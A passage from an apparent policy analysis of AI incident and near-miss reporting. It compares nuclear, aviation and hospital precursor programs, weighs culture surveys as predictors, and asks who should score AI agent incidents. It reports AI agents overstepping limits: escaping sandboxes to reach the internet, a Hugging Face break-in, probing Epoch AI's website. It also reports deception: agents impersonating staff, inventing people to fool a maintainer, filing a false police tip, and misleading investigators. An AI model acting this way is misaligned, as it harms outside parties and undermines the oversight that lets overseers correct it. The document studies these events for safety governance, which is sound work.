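| Near misses in the audit | 50 | 50 |
| Already detected | 40 | 15 |
| Already reported | 36 | 6 |
| Share of all near misses reported | 72% | 12% |
| Estimated hazard rate | 72 / 0.72 = 100 | 36 / 0.12 = 300 |

With only 50 events, the share that B reported could plausibly be anything from 6 to 24 percent, which puts its hazard rate between about 150 and 640. A's would be between about 90 and 120. Even a small audit could therefore show that B is more dangerous, but not by how much.

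The method assumes that the audit finds a representative sample of all near misses. If some events are hard for everyone to spot, such as an agent's quiet misuse of a permission it was supposed to have, both the developer and the auditors will tend to miss them, just as a common cause can disable two diesel generators at once. The audit will then overestimate the developer's detection rate and underestimate the hazard.

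Events that outsiders come across by accident provide a rougher version of the same check. If outsiders discover ten near misses in a year and the developer already knew about eight, its detection is probably decent, but if it knew about none, its own count is unreliable. Outsiders only see events that leave the company's systems, so this check doesn't measure how well the developer detects events that stay inside them.

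Automatic logs remove most of the effect of fear and embarrassment on near-miss counts, and AI developers can use them more easily than hospitals can because an agent's actions usually leave a transcript. The count then depends on how the developer searches the logs. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, it found a model that its earlier review had missed, though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. A developer that improves its search should also run the new version on its old logs, or the higher count will look like a rise in the hazard.

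The ratio of minor to severe events is easier to obtain because it requires no access to a company's systems. Severe events are hard to hide, so a company that reports many of them but few minor ones is probably missing minor ones. If both developers had 50 minor near misses for every severe one, and every severe one came to light, A would report 36 minor events per severe event and B would report six.

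Park and Yoon report that South Korea's rate of non-fatal workplace injuries was a fifth of the average in 15 EU countries, while its rate of fatal ones was five times as high. If both figures were accurate, a workplace injury in Korea was roughly 25 times as likely to be fatal as one in those countries. Korea's stricter definition explains some of this gap, since injuries there must need more than three days of medical treatment to qualify for compensation, but under-reporting probably explains much of the rest. Park and Yoon surveyed one large Korean electronics company that had recorded no work-related muscle or joint disorders since 2016. Of the 2,862 employees who replied, 55 percent had felt such symptoms in the past year, and about four in ten of those thought work was at least half responsible. Only 12 percent of the employees who received the survey replied, and people in pain may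 have been more likely to do so, but the company clearly had some work-related disorders that it had not recorded.

Nobody knows the normal ratio of minor to severe events for AI, so an analyst can compare developers with one another but can't say that six minor events per severe one is too few. The ratio also falls if a developer's mishaps are in fact more serious, and it depends on who reports them. In the English data, doctors were about three times as likely as other staff to report deaths, while pharmacies were especially likely to report incidents that did no harm. A developer whose reports all come from its security team may have an unusual mix of minor and severe events for similar reasons.

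Time to detection measures how well a developer watches its agents. Finding an unauthorised connection within an hour suggests better monitoring than finding it after six weeks, and leaves less time for harm. But the median time covers only events that somebody found. A developer that finds half its near misses within a day and never finds the rest will have a median of less than a day. If it then searches its old logs and finds the other half, its median will get much longer, although its monitoring has improved. Developers should therefore publish separate figures for live detection and for searches of old logs.

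### What a public ledger can say

Some of these measures are available for real AI incidents. In 2026 Manifold Security, a security vendor, compiled 59 incidents from public cases. A security control caught 11 of them, outsiders were the first to notice 18, and the median time to disclosure was 70 days.

These results look poor. Controls caught 19 percent of the incidents, and outsiders noticed 31 percent first. This fits the summer's events, in which Hugging Face's staff and a volunteer maintainer did much of the detection. The 18 cases are enough to show that outsiders often learn of a problem before the company responsible does.

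The percentages can't be read as detection rates because the ledger contains only incidents that became public. When a control stops an agent and nobody outside is affected, the company has little reason to announce it. If companies published only one in 50 of the incidents that controls caught, but all of the others, the 11 public cases that controls caught would represent 550. Controls would then have caught 92 percent of the total (550 of 598). The one-in-50 figure is invented, but nothing in the ledger rules it out. The ledger also omits incidents that nobody has noticed, which would lower the share that controls caught. A vendor that sells security products also benefits if existing controls look weak, so it would be useful for someone else to classify the same 59 cases.

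The 70 days combine the time it took to notice an incident with the time the company then took to disclose it. Anthropic discovered its model's false police tip after 72 days and disclosed it publicly 11 days later, so most of that delay came before detection. Another company might notice an incident within an hour and spend ten weeks on legal review before disclosing it. The total delay would be about the same, but better monitoring would shorten the first delay, while the second would require a disclosure deadline.

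The delay also distorts any trend. If half of all incidents take more than 70 days to become public, then the ledger is missing about half of the incidents from 70 days before it closed and most of the newer ones. Recent months will therefore appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. The true median delay is probably longer than 70 days, since the slowest disclosures haven't happened yet.

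The ledger also doesn't give the number of agent-hours behind the 59 incidents, so readers can't calculate a hazard rate from it. A developer with many entries may just run more agents or disclose incidents more candidly.

### Padding the count

If regulators or customers treat a high count as a sign of good culture, developers will have a reason to inflate it. B could go from 36 reports to 100 by logging 64 trivial events, such as agents that requested a forbidden web page once and gave up. It would appear more open than A without having learned of any more near misses. Padding need not be dishonest. Some American pilots file brief reports mainly to qualify for limited immunity, and the vague federal definition of an incident would let a developer count one bad test run as one event or a dozen.

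Data from English hospitals provide a little evidence that high counts aren't always padded. Hutchinson and colleagues found that hospitals with higher reporting rates had a smaller proportion of slips, trips and falls among their reports, which suggests that their extra reports covered other kinds of incident. But the data come from the mid-2000s, when hospitals had less to gain from a high count because the National Patient Safety Agency didn't begin publishing each hospital's figures until 2009.

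Rewarding low counts is probably worse, because it discourages people from reporting real events. Moore and colleagues describe a study of manufacturing workers in which 30 percent had lost working time or had their duties restricted because of an injury, but only 5 percent had an injury in the official log. Senior managers had set unrealistic goals for the number of recordable injuries, and the researchers concluded that the incentive program discouraged accurate reporting.

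A safer target is the share of audited near misses that a developer had already reported. B's 64 trivial reports wouldn't change this figure, because B would still have reported only six of the 50 near misses the auditors found. A developer could raise its share by reporting every odd line in its logs, so auditors would also have to check how many of its reports describe real near misses. For B, that would be 36 out of 100 with the trivial reports included. Auditors need access to a developer's logs to find the near misses it didn't report, and a public ledger can't replace that access.

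## Testing culture measures against precursor scores

A culture measure can help prevent accidents only if it identifies weak organisations before something goes wrong. To test one, a researcher would rate the culture of many units, such as plants or teams, and then record their precursors for a year or more. If the measure works, units with better ratings should have fewer severe precursors, find them sooner and repeat them less often. The ratings have to come first because knowing about a failure can influence them. Auditors and inspectors thought well of Davis-Besse until workers found the hole in its reactor head, after which its poor culture seemed obvious.

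### Culture surveys at American nuclear plants

The closest nuclear study used performance indicators instead of precursor scores. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a survey at 63 nuclear sites, 97 percent of those operating in the United States. Between June and August 2010, 2,876 people gave usable answers, about 46 per site. They rated 110 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", on a seven-point scale.

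The researchers kept 60 of the statements and compared each site's average score on them with 11 indicators for 2010 and again for 2011. The table shows seven of the indicators. A negative correlation means sites with better culture scores tended to have fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Indicator | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
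| Safety concerns that workers took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Worker injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The 2011 figures are the fairer test, because the 2010 figures include events that workers already knew about when they answered the survey. Morrow and colleagues write that the relationships tended to be stronger in 2010, the year of the survey. But for the overall culture score, the average across all 11 indicators was about the same in both years (−0.26 and −0.27).

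These relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.27 accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in shutdowns between sites, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.02 to −0.49. If both quantities followed a normal distribution, a site with more shutdowns than average would have a below-average culture score about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

Some of the indicators also depend on the NRC's judgement. An inspector who already suspects that a plant has a poor culture may be quicker to blame a finding on culture. Shutdowns and chemical impurities depend less on judgement, so their correlations are more convincing. Injuries had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year, which suggests that a convenient safety statistic may be a poor indicator of the risk of a major accident.

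The survey also shows that statements about personal responsibility, such as a duty to raise concerns, are worth avoiding. They averaged 6.54 out of 7 and predicted almost nothing. People rate themselves generously, so questions about managers and colleagues are probably more informative.

In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) reviewed the precursors from 2015 to 2024 that involved inspection findings. Where the finding had a significant effect on risk, the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programs, which plants use to record and fix problems. This fits the survey's result for findings about identifying and fixing problems.

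However, only 51 percent of the decade's precursors came from inspection findings. The NRC issues a finding only when it thinks the licensee did something wrong, so organisational causes are almost guaranteed among these precursors. The review also doesn't compare these plants with plants that had no precursors, whose procedures may have been just as bad.

### Evidence from other industries

A leak of oil or gas on an offshore platform can start a major accident, so leaks are a closer match for precursors. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compares leaks on 28 installations with a survey of safety climate, meaning workers' shared perceptions of how their employer treats safety. Installations with worse scores had more leaks in the following 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. But installations with worse scores also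 had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey, so poor climate may cause leaks, or leaks may lower workers' opinion of the climate.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) compared survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one company that handles hazardous chemicals with incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. Sites that employees considered tidier had fewer of the more serious spills and releases in the following year (a correlation of −0.42). None of the 12 survey questions correlated significantly with near misses involving spills and releases. Sites with a good culture may have had fewer near misses but reported a larger share of them, or there may have been no relationship.

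Only seven of the 96 correlations in the table for spills and releases were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about five. The result for tidiness is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the rest are weak. The company's most severe incidents, such as those with property damage above $150,000, were too rare to analyse.

*Interpretive Guide to “Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance”* (King and Hammond, 2023) reprints a study that King, Hammond and two colleagues did of a contractor that manages radioactive waste at Hanford in Washington State. The study compared culture surveys from 2017 and 2020 with 29 indicators, including the number of problems the company found itself and the age of its unresolved problem reports. Most of the indicator data predated each survey. Only 6 percent of the monthly correlations and 2 percent of the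 quarterly ones were statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

Some of the study's other results look much stronger, but several come from fitting four culture factors to only seven quarters of data, so even a near-perfect fit is weak evidence. One calculation linked better leadership scores to more unexpected events, such as broken pipes. The paper suggests that visits from executives distract workers, or that workers who trust their leaders become complacent, but chance is a simpler explanation.

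A real relationship across many sites may still not help a manager judge a single site. Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, checked whether safety climate surveys would have given warning of three major close calls on Norwegian offshore installations. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year earlier, and their scores had changed so little over time that managers might well have ignored the changes.

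In aviation, Sexton and Klinect (2017) used trained observers, so their results didn't depend on pilots' willingness to report mistakes. They compared airline crews' answers about morale and safety culture with what the observers saw when the same crews flew ordinary passenger flights. Answers on both topics were related to the pilots' behaviour, though pilots may fly more carefully with an observer on board.

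The US Navy has more data, but they are harder to interpret. A slide by the consultancy Futron Aviation (2019) shows 117 mishaps among the quarter with the lowest climate scores and 51 among the quarter with the highest, all within two years of a survey. It doesn't show whether the mishaps came before or after the survey. It also leaves out flying hours, so the low scorers may have had more mishaps only because they flew more.

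A large sample also can't make up for a poor questionnaire. Buttrey, O'Connor and colleagues analysed answers from 110,014 Navy aircrew to a 61-question safety survey and could not find a stable pattern in how the questions grouped together. They think many people skimmed the questions and chose an answer that seemed reasonable.

### Designing the test for an AI developer

None of these studies covers an AI developer, so the strength of any relationship there is unknown. There are too few frontier developers to compare whole companies, so a test would have to compare teams or training programs. A training program here means everyone who works on training a particular model.

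Researchers would first rate each team's culture with a survey, interviews and behavioural signs. Carroll describes one such sign at the Millstone nuclear plant, which withdrew from "nonessential" industry activities in the 1980s and so lost contact with knowledgeable people elsewhere. A similar sign at an AI developer might be that a team stops sending anyone to other teams' incident reviews.

Relying on a survey alone would be risky because teams are small. In Morrow and colleagues' data, a site's average score had a reliability of about 0.73 (1 would mean no noise). If teams differ from each other as much as plants do, an average from eight people would have a reliability of 0.32. A true correlation of −0.40 would then appear as about −0.23, and researchers would need nearly 150 teams for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Few developers are likely to have that many teams running agents,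 so several would probably have to pool their data.

Teams may differ more than plants do, which would make the test easier, as Edmondson's hospital units suggest. But *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that, at one plant, a specialised safety culture scale failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed.

After the ratings, researchers would record events for a fixed period, along with each team's agent-hours, and calculate five outcomes:

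| Outcome | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted events | Total severity score per million agent-hours | One severe event can outweigh all the others |
| Share self-detected | Events the team found first, divided by all known events | Leaves out events that nobody found |
| Days to detection | From the start of an event to its discovery | Searching old logs adds long delays |
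| Days to correction | From discovery to a fix that someone has tested | Leaves out problems that nobody has fixed yet |
| Recurrence | Share of events with a cause the team already knew about | Depends on how broadly analysts define a cause |

Aviation has a measure similar to the number of days to correction. *Measurable Outcomes of Safety Culture in Aviation* (Goodheart and Smith, 2014) includes the time taken to resolve hazard reports among the recognised indicators of safety performance. Researchers should also track the age of unresolved problems, as the Hanford contractor does, because otherwise a team that never fixes its hardest problems will appear to fix problems quickly.

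A correction can be fast but ineffective. For example, OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in July 2026, and agents were back on the internet within days. Events can also be hard to assign to one team. In the same case, one group noticed warning signs in May and others handled the response in July. Researchers could assign each event to the team responsible for the barrier that failed, as long as they adopt this rule before they see the results.

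### How exposure and monitoring can reverse the result

Suppose team A has a good culture rating and team B has a poor one. A's agents do three times as much work, and B's have twice as many near misses per hour. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 3 million | 1 million |
| Near misses that happened | 60 | 40 |
| Found if both teams detect 30% | 18 | 12 |
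| Found per million agent-hours | 6 | 12 |
| Found if A detects 90% and B detects 30% | 54 | 12 |
| Found per million agent-hours | 18 | 12 |

If teams A and B both detect 30 percent of their near misses, A finds more than B, and its good culture rating looks like a mistake. Dividing by agent-hours corrects this, because A's rate per agent-hour is half of B's. If A then installs a better monitor, its recorded rate triples and it looks worse than B again, although its agents behave as they did before.

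Researchers can avoid this by running the same automatic search on both teams' logs instead of counting what each team found. They should also compare teams that do similarly dangerous work.

### When the ratings and the records affect each other

An interviewer who has heard about a team's break-in will probably rate its culture lower. An analyst who knows about a team's poor rating may give its next event a higher severity score. Either would produce a correlation between culture ratings and severity scores even if culture had no effect.

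Blind scoring deals with much of this. One group rates the culture, and another scores the events from files that omit the names of teams and people. Blinding works less well for famous events such as the Hugging Face break-in, which most analysts would recognise from the facts alone. Researchers could report results with and without such events.

Blind scoring doesn't help with what employees remember when they answer a survey. In Morrow and colleagues' data, culture scores had a correlation of −0.37 with shutdowns in 2010. If a site's shutdowns in 2010 and 2011 had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), this alone could produce a correlation between culture scores and the next year's shutdowns of:

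−0.37 × 0.5 ≈ −0.19

The actual figure was −0.27, so past problems could explain most of it. To test whether a culture rating adds anything, researchers would have to check whether it predicts events better than the team's record does.

Culture also affects which events people report, and the effect can differ between internal and external reports. Open teams may file more near-miss reports within the company, but in 2011 workers at nuclear sites with better culture scores took fewer concerns to the NRC, perhaps because they trusted their managers to act. Automatic logs remove most of this effect if the team can't control them. The logs also need a backup. OpenAI lost its agents' messages when it rebuilt the service in July.

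### New models and few severe events

A developer may replace its model halfway through the study, whereas a reactor changes little from year to year. Suppose half the teams receive a new model in April, and its agents break their limits three times as often as the old model's. If managers give new models to their most trusted teams first, the teams with the best culture could have the most events. Researchers should therefore compare teams that used the same model in the same months, although this leaves fewer events in each comparison.

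Severe events will be scarce. Suppose poorly rated teams have twice as many severe events per agent-hour as well-rated ones, and both groups run their agents for the same number of hours. Researchers would need about 70 severe events in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Developers disclosed only about 30 cases of any severity between July and October 2026, and some of them probably shared a cause.

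Minor events are more common than severe ones, but using them means assuming that culture affects both in similar ways. I would use recurrence and days to correction as the main outcomes in a first test, since both can be measured using minor events and are closer to what managers control.

### Predictions and incentives

Researchers who test many culture factors against many outcomes can easily find a relationship that isn't there. Comparing nine factors with five outcomes takes 45 tests. If the tests are independent and culture has no effect, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one result will be statistically significant at the 5 percent level (1 − 0.95⁴⁵).

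Registering predictions in advance limits researchers' ability to explain away a surprising result, such as the Hanford link between good leadership and broken pipes, by saying the theory had allowed for it. They could publish a single main prediction, for example that teams in the bottom third for culture will take at least 50 percent longer to correct problems. They should also publish how they will count events and what result would show that the measure had failed.

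Teams may try to improve their scores if bonuses or promotions depend on them. Managers could coach employees before a survey, or close a problem report before anyone has tested the fix. Survey respondents at Hanford also described people filing safety reports to retaliate against other departments. Developers can reduce these incentives by not sharing individual teams' scores with the people who decide pay.

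Sealing the culture ratings until the study ends would also stop managers from acting on them. If managers helped every team with a poor rating, those teams might have fewer events, and an accurate measure would look useless. But researchers can't withhold evidence of an immediate danger, such as employees' reports that their manager has told them to ignore alerts. They would have to warn the developer, record what it changed, and analyse that team separately.

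## Who should score AI precursor events

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, held most of the records of what they had done, chose the seven days that outside investigators would examine, and decided what to fix. Running a precursor program involves reporting events, holding the evidence, scoring the events, and acting on the scores. If one organisation does all four, nobody else can tell whether a low score is accurate or just suits the organisation.

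### How nuclear power and aviation divide the work

| Job | Nuclear power | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The plant's licensee, by law | Pilots, controllers and airlines, through several programs |
| Holding the evidence | The licensee, with NRC inspectors on site | Airlines (recorder data), the FAA (radar data) and NASA (confidential reports) |
| Scoring | NRC research staff | Airlines for their own events, the FAA for faults across a fleet |
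| Acting | The licensee, and NRC licensing and inspection staff | Airlines and the FAA |

The NRC both regulates reactors and scores their precursors, but different staff do the two jobs. This separation mattered at Davis-Besse, where the agency published a high score even though it reflected badly on the licensing staff who had let the plant keep running. A licensee can comment on a score but can't set it. INPO, the industry's own safety body, has usefully criticized the scores, as in the 1982 dispute over the first national estimate.

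Aviation spreads the jobs more widely, which can leave one of them undone. Before the 2025 collision near Washington, nobody routinely scored the FAA's radar data on helicopters, and the NTSB had no right to request the data in advance. The forecast for the 737 MAX may never have reached the officials who could have grounded the fleet. A scorer therefore needs a right to the evidence, and someone with authority must be required to respond to the score.

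Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, dams and rail. When the law requires companies to report, the reports usually go to a regulator. Agencies that can't punish anyone usually run systems meant for learning. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. A government that wants both may need two systems.

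Eight of the nine industries also had more than independent incident databases. The main AI databases lack the detail needed to learn from incidents, and most of the top contributors to the largest one come from civil society, not industry.

### What developers have to report

Most of the binding rules cover harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions, which appear below alongside two voluntary channels.

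| Channel | Events covered | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer | Only through the deception clause |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | The same definition | Only through the deception clause |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | No |
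| Federal practices of October 2026 | Control incidents and control near-misses | Yes, voluntarily |
| SAFE, an industry proposal | Unauthorised access to outside systems, breaches of confidential information, and continued probing of a suspected real target | Some |

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The EU allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for anything else.

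California's deception clause is the only trigger in SB 53 or the EU act that doesn't require confirmed harm, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The clause probably wouldn't cover the agent that offered malicious code to an open-source project, because it invented people to deceive the project's maintainer rather than its developer. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold either, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

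OpenAI did notify the EU about Hugging Face, but GovAI points out that EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes 2026 amendments under which some providers now report directly to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, instead of to national authorities. The same people should then at least see comparable events.

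New York's law creates an agency to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the law still gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that the reports will be unreliable until somebody develops standards for describing incidents.

In their practices, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to meet their legal duties first and then voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The White House was firmer in October, when its Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process a few days later, so the demand came before there was a process for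 meeting it. By contrast, EU privacy law combines a 72-hour deadline, a named authority and fines.

Other proposals would go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes incident reporting and independent audits but would override state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win enough votes to survive a veto, though he is less sure of this than of tighter export controls. Singapore's prime minister suggested a small international incident-reporting pilot in October, partly because near misses may not trigger existing requirements (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

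These laws and proposals mainly cover who reports what. The federal practices call for severity scores but leave companies to set up the scoring, so developers will score their own near misses unless that changes.

### Developers

A developer has the saved model, the test environment, the logs and the engineers who built the safeguards, so nobody else can rerun an event without its help. The developer can also produce a first score within days, soon enough to affect the next training run.

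A developer also has an interest in a low score and can get one without lying. The plausible range for the refused code was so wide that a company could choose a figure near the bottom and defend every step. If each tenfold drop in score brings ten times as many events, as Corcoran's rule of thumb for severity would suggest, a developer that understates every score by a factor of three will show only a third as many events above any threshold.

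Honest mistakes can also make scores too low. The OpenAI responders who let the test continue in June may have misjudged the danger. If so, a score from them that day would have been too low.

Developers' commitments to report have also varied. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found no information about an Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents. Less than a year later, Anthropic voluntarily told the government about its model's visa applications. This is encouraging, but voluntary reporting can end when a company's managers or finances change.

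### Regulators

A regulator can demand evidence and apply one scale to every company. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a regime, modelled partly on aviation and nuclear power, that would give a government agency broad authority to demand evidence. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the system is safe enough. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify the agency of an incident within 24 hours, and the agency could then obtain the information it needed to investigate.

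This definition covers near misses without a separate rule for them. If a developer claims that its test agents can't reach the internet, an agent that reaches it weakens the claim even if nobody is harmed. The claims would also give scorers a list of the barriers the developer was relying on, which the AI field otherwise lacks. However, a developer could write claims so vague that almost no event would contradict them.

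The main objection to having a regulator score events is that companies may say less to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim add that regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could damage their own reputation. Separating the scorers from the enforcement staff, as the NRC does, helps with both problems but doesn't remove them, since both groups still work for the same agency.

A government body without enforcement powers avoids some of this. The UK's AISI has the technical skill to score agent events and has published a candid account of one of its own. But it ran the exercise in which agents attacked real people, so it could not have scored that case neutrally. Irregular, the startup that ran tests for several developers, would have the same conflict. A sensible rule is that whoever ran a test doesn't score what went wrong in it, although this could leave few qualified scorers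 in a small field.

### Outside bodies

METR and Redwood Research had no stake in a low score when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. GovAI says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because of their limited scope. This investigation covered seven days, which included the break-in but less than a fifth of the time agents had unintended internet access. That would have been a serious problem for scoring, because a scorer who multiplies risk by duration, as the NRC does for a degraded condition, would have left out most of the exposure.

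A permanent agency could set its own scope. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent board that would investigate significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. The obvious model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which lets outside parties take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim report that access to information about the accident gives companies a reason to cooperate. A developer might similarly let outsiders score its own near miss in exchange for learning how another company's sandbox failed.

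Evaluators who work inside a company could see events that it doesn't report. By December 2026, OpenAI had announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #197*. Resident inspectors are the nuclear equivalent, but relying on them can be risky. At Davis-Besse, the senior inspector knew of the deposits and trusted the company to deal with them.

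Outside scorers also need funding. If a developer pays its own scorer and can replace it the next year, the scorer has a reason to score events leniently. Aviation's confidential reporting system separates payment from control, since the FAA funds it and NASA runs it. AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate board could choose who scores each event.

### The SAFE proposal

Industry's own candidate is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies published a draft for it on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to aviation's confidential reporting system and says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control its findings.

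Members would send SAFE an initial report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days "when appropriate", and describe their repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. They would have to report a breach even if they had believed the target was simulated, a rule that would have covered Anthropic's three break-ins.

SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls, which makes it more like aviation's confidential system than the NRC's. It could still supply a scorer with consistent evidence, since members would preserve prompts, records of agents' actions, and the permissions and credentials the agents used.

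Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who clipped the controlled airspace, argues in CircleID that pilots trust NASA because it is public and has no enforcement power or commercial interest. He considers this the most important part of the aviation model and thinks the comparison leaves it out. SAFE would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers", whereas he wants public-interest institutions to help define incident categories from the start. He cites the internet's naming system, where private coordination began in 1998 but did not gain broad international legitimacy until 2016.

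A reader, Justin Flores, replied that pilots file reports partly because they receive limited immunity, which lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies. He also said that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft even if its pilot reports nothing, while the public often learned of the AI cases only when developers chose to disclose them. Accascina conceded the point but answered that a common record would still be better than none. That is a fair defence of SAFE as a way to learn, but its reports would not reliably measure how often near misses happen.

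### Who keeps the evidence

A scorer isn't fully independent if the developer controls the evidence. Developers can also lose evidence easily, as OpenAI did in July when it accidentally deleted its agents' messages. GovAI wants the law to specify what developers must preserve. A stronger law would require developers to send copies of their logs automatically to a custodian, who couldn't read them without a reason but could prevent anyone from deleting them.

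Some evidence of these events already exists outside the developer, in the logs of affected systems. An executive of the security firm Mitiga argues in TechRadar that these logs are valuable because the agent did not write them, and that an agent's account of its own actions needs to be checked. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this.

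A scorer needs evidence from both sides of an event to avoid guessing at part of what happened, as a case from October 2026 shows. During an alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. A website's owner can usually establish what the agents requested and which defences held, but the people running the evaluation hold the records needed to tell whether the agents had instructions to stay away or would have kept trying.

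Logs will also miss some events. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were ordinary production failures, so the share may differ for agents that break their limits, but the finding is a good reason to keep a reporting channel open for employees and outsiders.

### Legal exposure and immunity

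A useful precursor report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in.

California officials had said the same break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. An event can therefore be too minor for mandatory reporting and still serious enough for a lawsuit. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it should write down as little as possible about its near misses. The federal practices don't mention legal privilege. A National Law Review article advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to keep some findings protected, which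 could also keep those findings from a scorer.

Several proposals would protect developers that report candidly. GovAI recommends pilot safe harbours, which would limit the legal consequences of reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests liability protection or a regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* adds a deposit that developers would get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

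A simple calculation shows how these ideas interact. Suppose reporting a near miss exposes a developer to legal costs L, and an auditor finds a hidden near miss with probability p. If the auditor finds it, the developer loses its deposit D and faces the legal costs as well. Reporting is cheaper than hiding if:

p × (D + L) > L, or D > L × (1 − p) / p

If L is $2 million and auditors find 10 percent of hidden events, the deposit has to exceed $18 million. A safe harbour that cuts the legal costs to $500,000 lowers that threshold to $4.5 million. Raising the auditors' success rate to 50 percent, with no safe harbour, lowers it to $2 million. These figures are invented and leave out damage to the company's reputation. In this example, better detection lowers the required deposit more than immunity does, and it doesn't require lawmakers to grant immunity.

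Aviation's immunity is also narrower than the immunity proposed for AI, because it covers only inadvertent violations by individuals. The closest equivalent for AI would protect an engineer who reports a mistake but leave the company liable for harm to others. This would be easier to defend in public, but managers would still have their own reasons to keep quiet.

Reporting can be mandatory and still candid. EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, treats the people who file reports non-punitively, and requires identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI rules.

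### Trade secrets and publication

A full account of a near miss may reveal how a company trains its models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting and cites the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. It proposes varying the detail in a report depending on whether the reader is the public, someone reproducing the event, or a court. Public versions would use broad categories instead of narrative, with enough reports in each that no single case stands out.

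Anonymizing reports works less well when there are only a few frontier developers. Removing an airline's name from one report among thousands protects the pilot, but experts could probably guess which developer had tested a particular kind of agent in a particular month. Broad categories also leave out the details needed to judge which barriers to an accident remained. A scorer would therefore need confidential access to the full record, and the public would have to rely on the scorer's summary.

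Publishing too much can also be dangerous. Wei and Heim note that spreading information about safety hazards is essential for learning, but spreading it about security vulnerabilities carries risks. An agent's break-in involves both, because the record of what went wrong may contain a working attack. The scorer could immediately publish the score, the barriers that failed and the main assumptions, and withhold the technical steps until the affected organisations have repaired their systems.

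Under Accascina's rule for SAFE, reports should stay confidential and lessons should be public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. He would let a company correct errors and point out specific dangers, but not decide alone whether publication is safe. The NRC treats licensees' comments on its draft analyses similarly.

### Splitting the score

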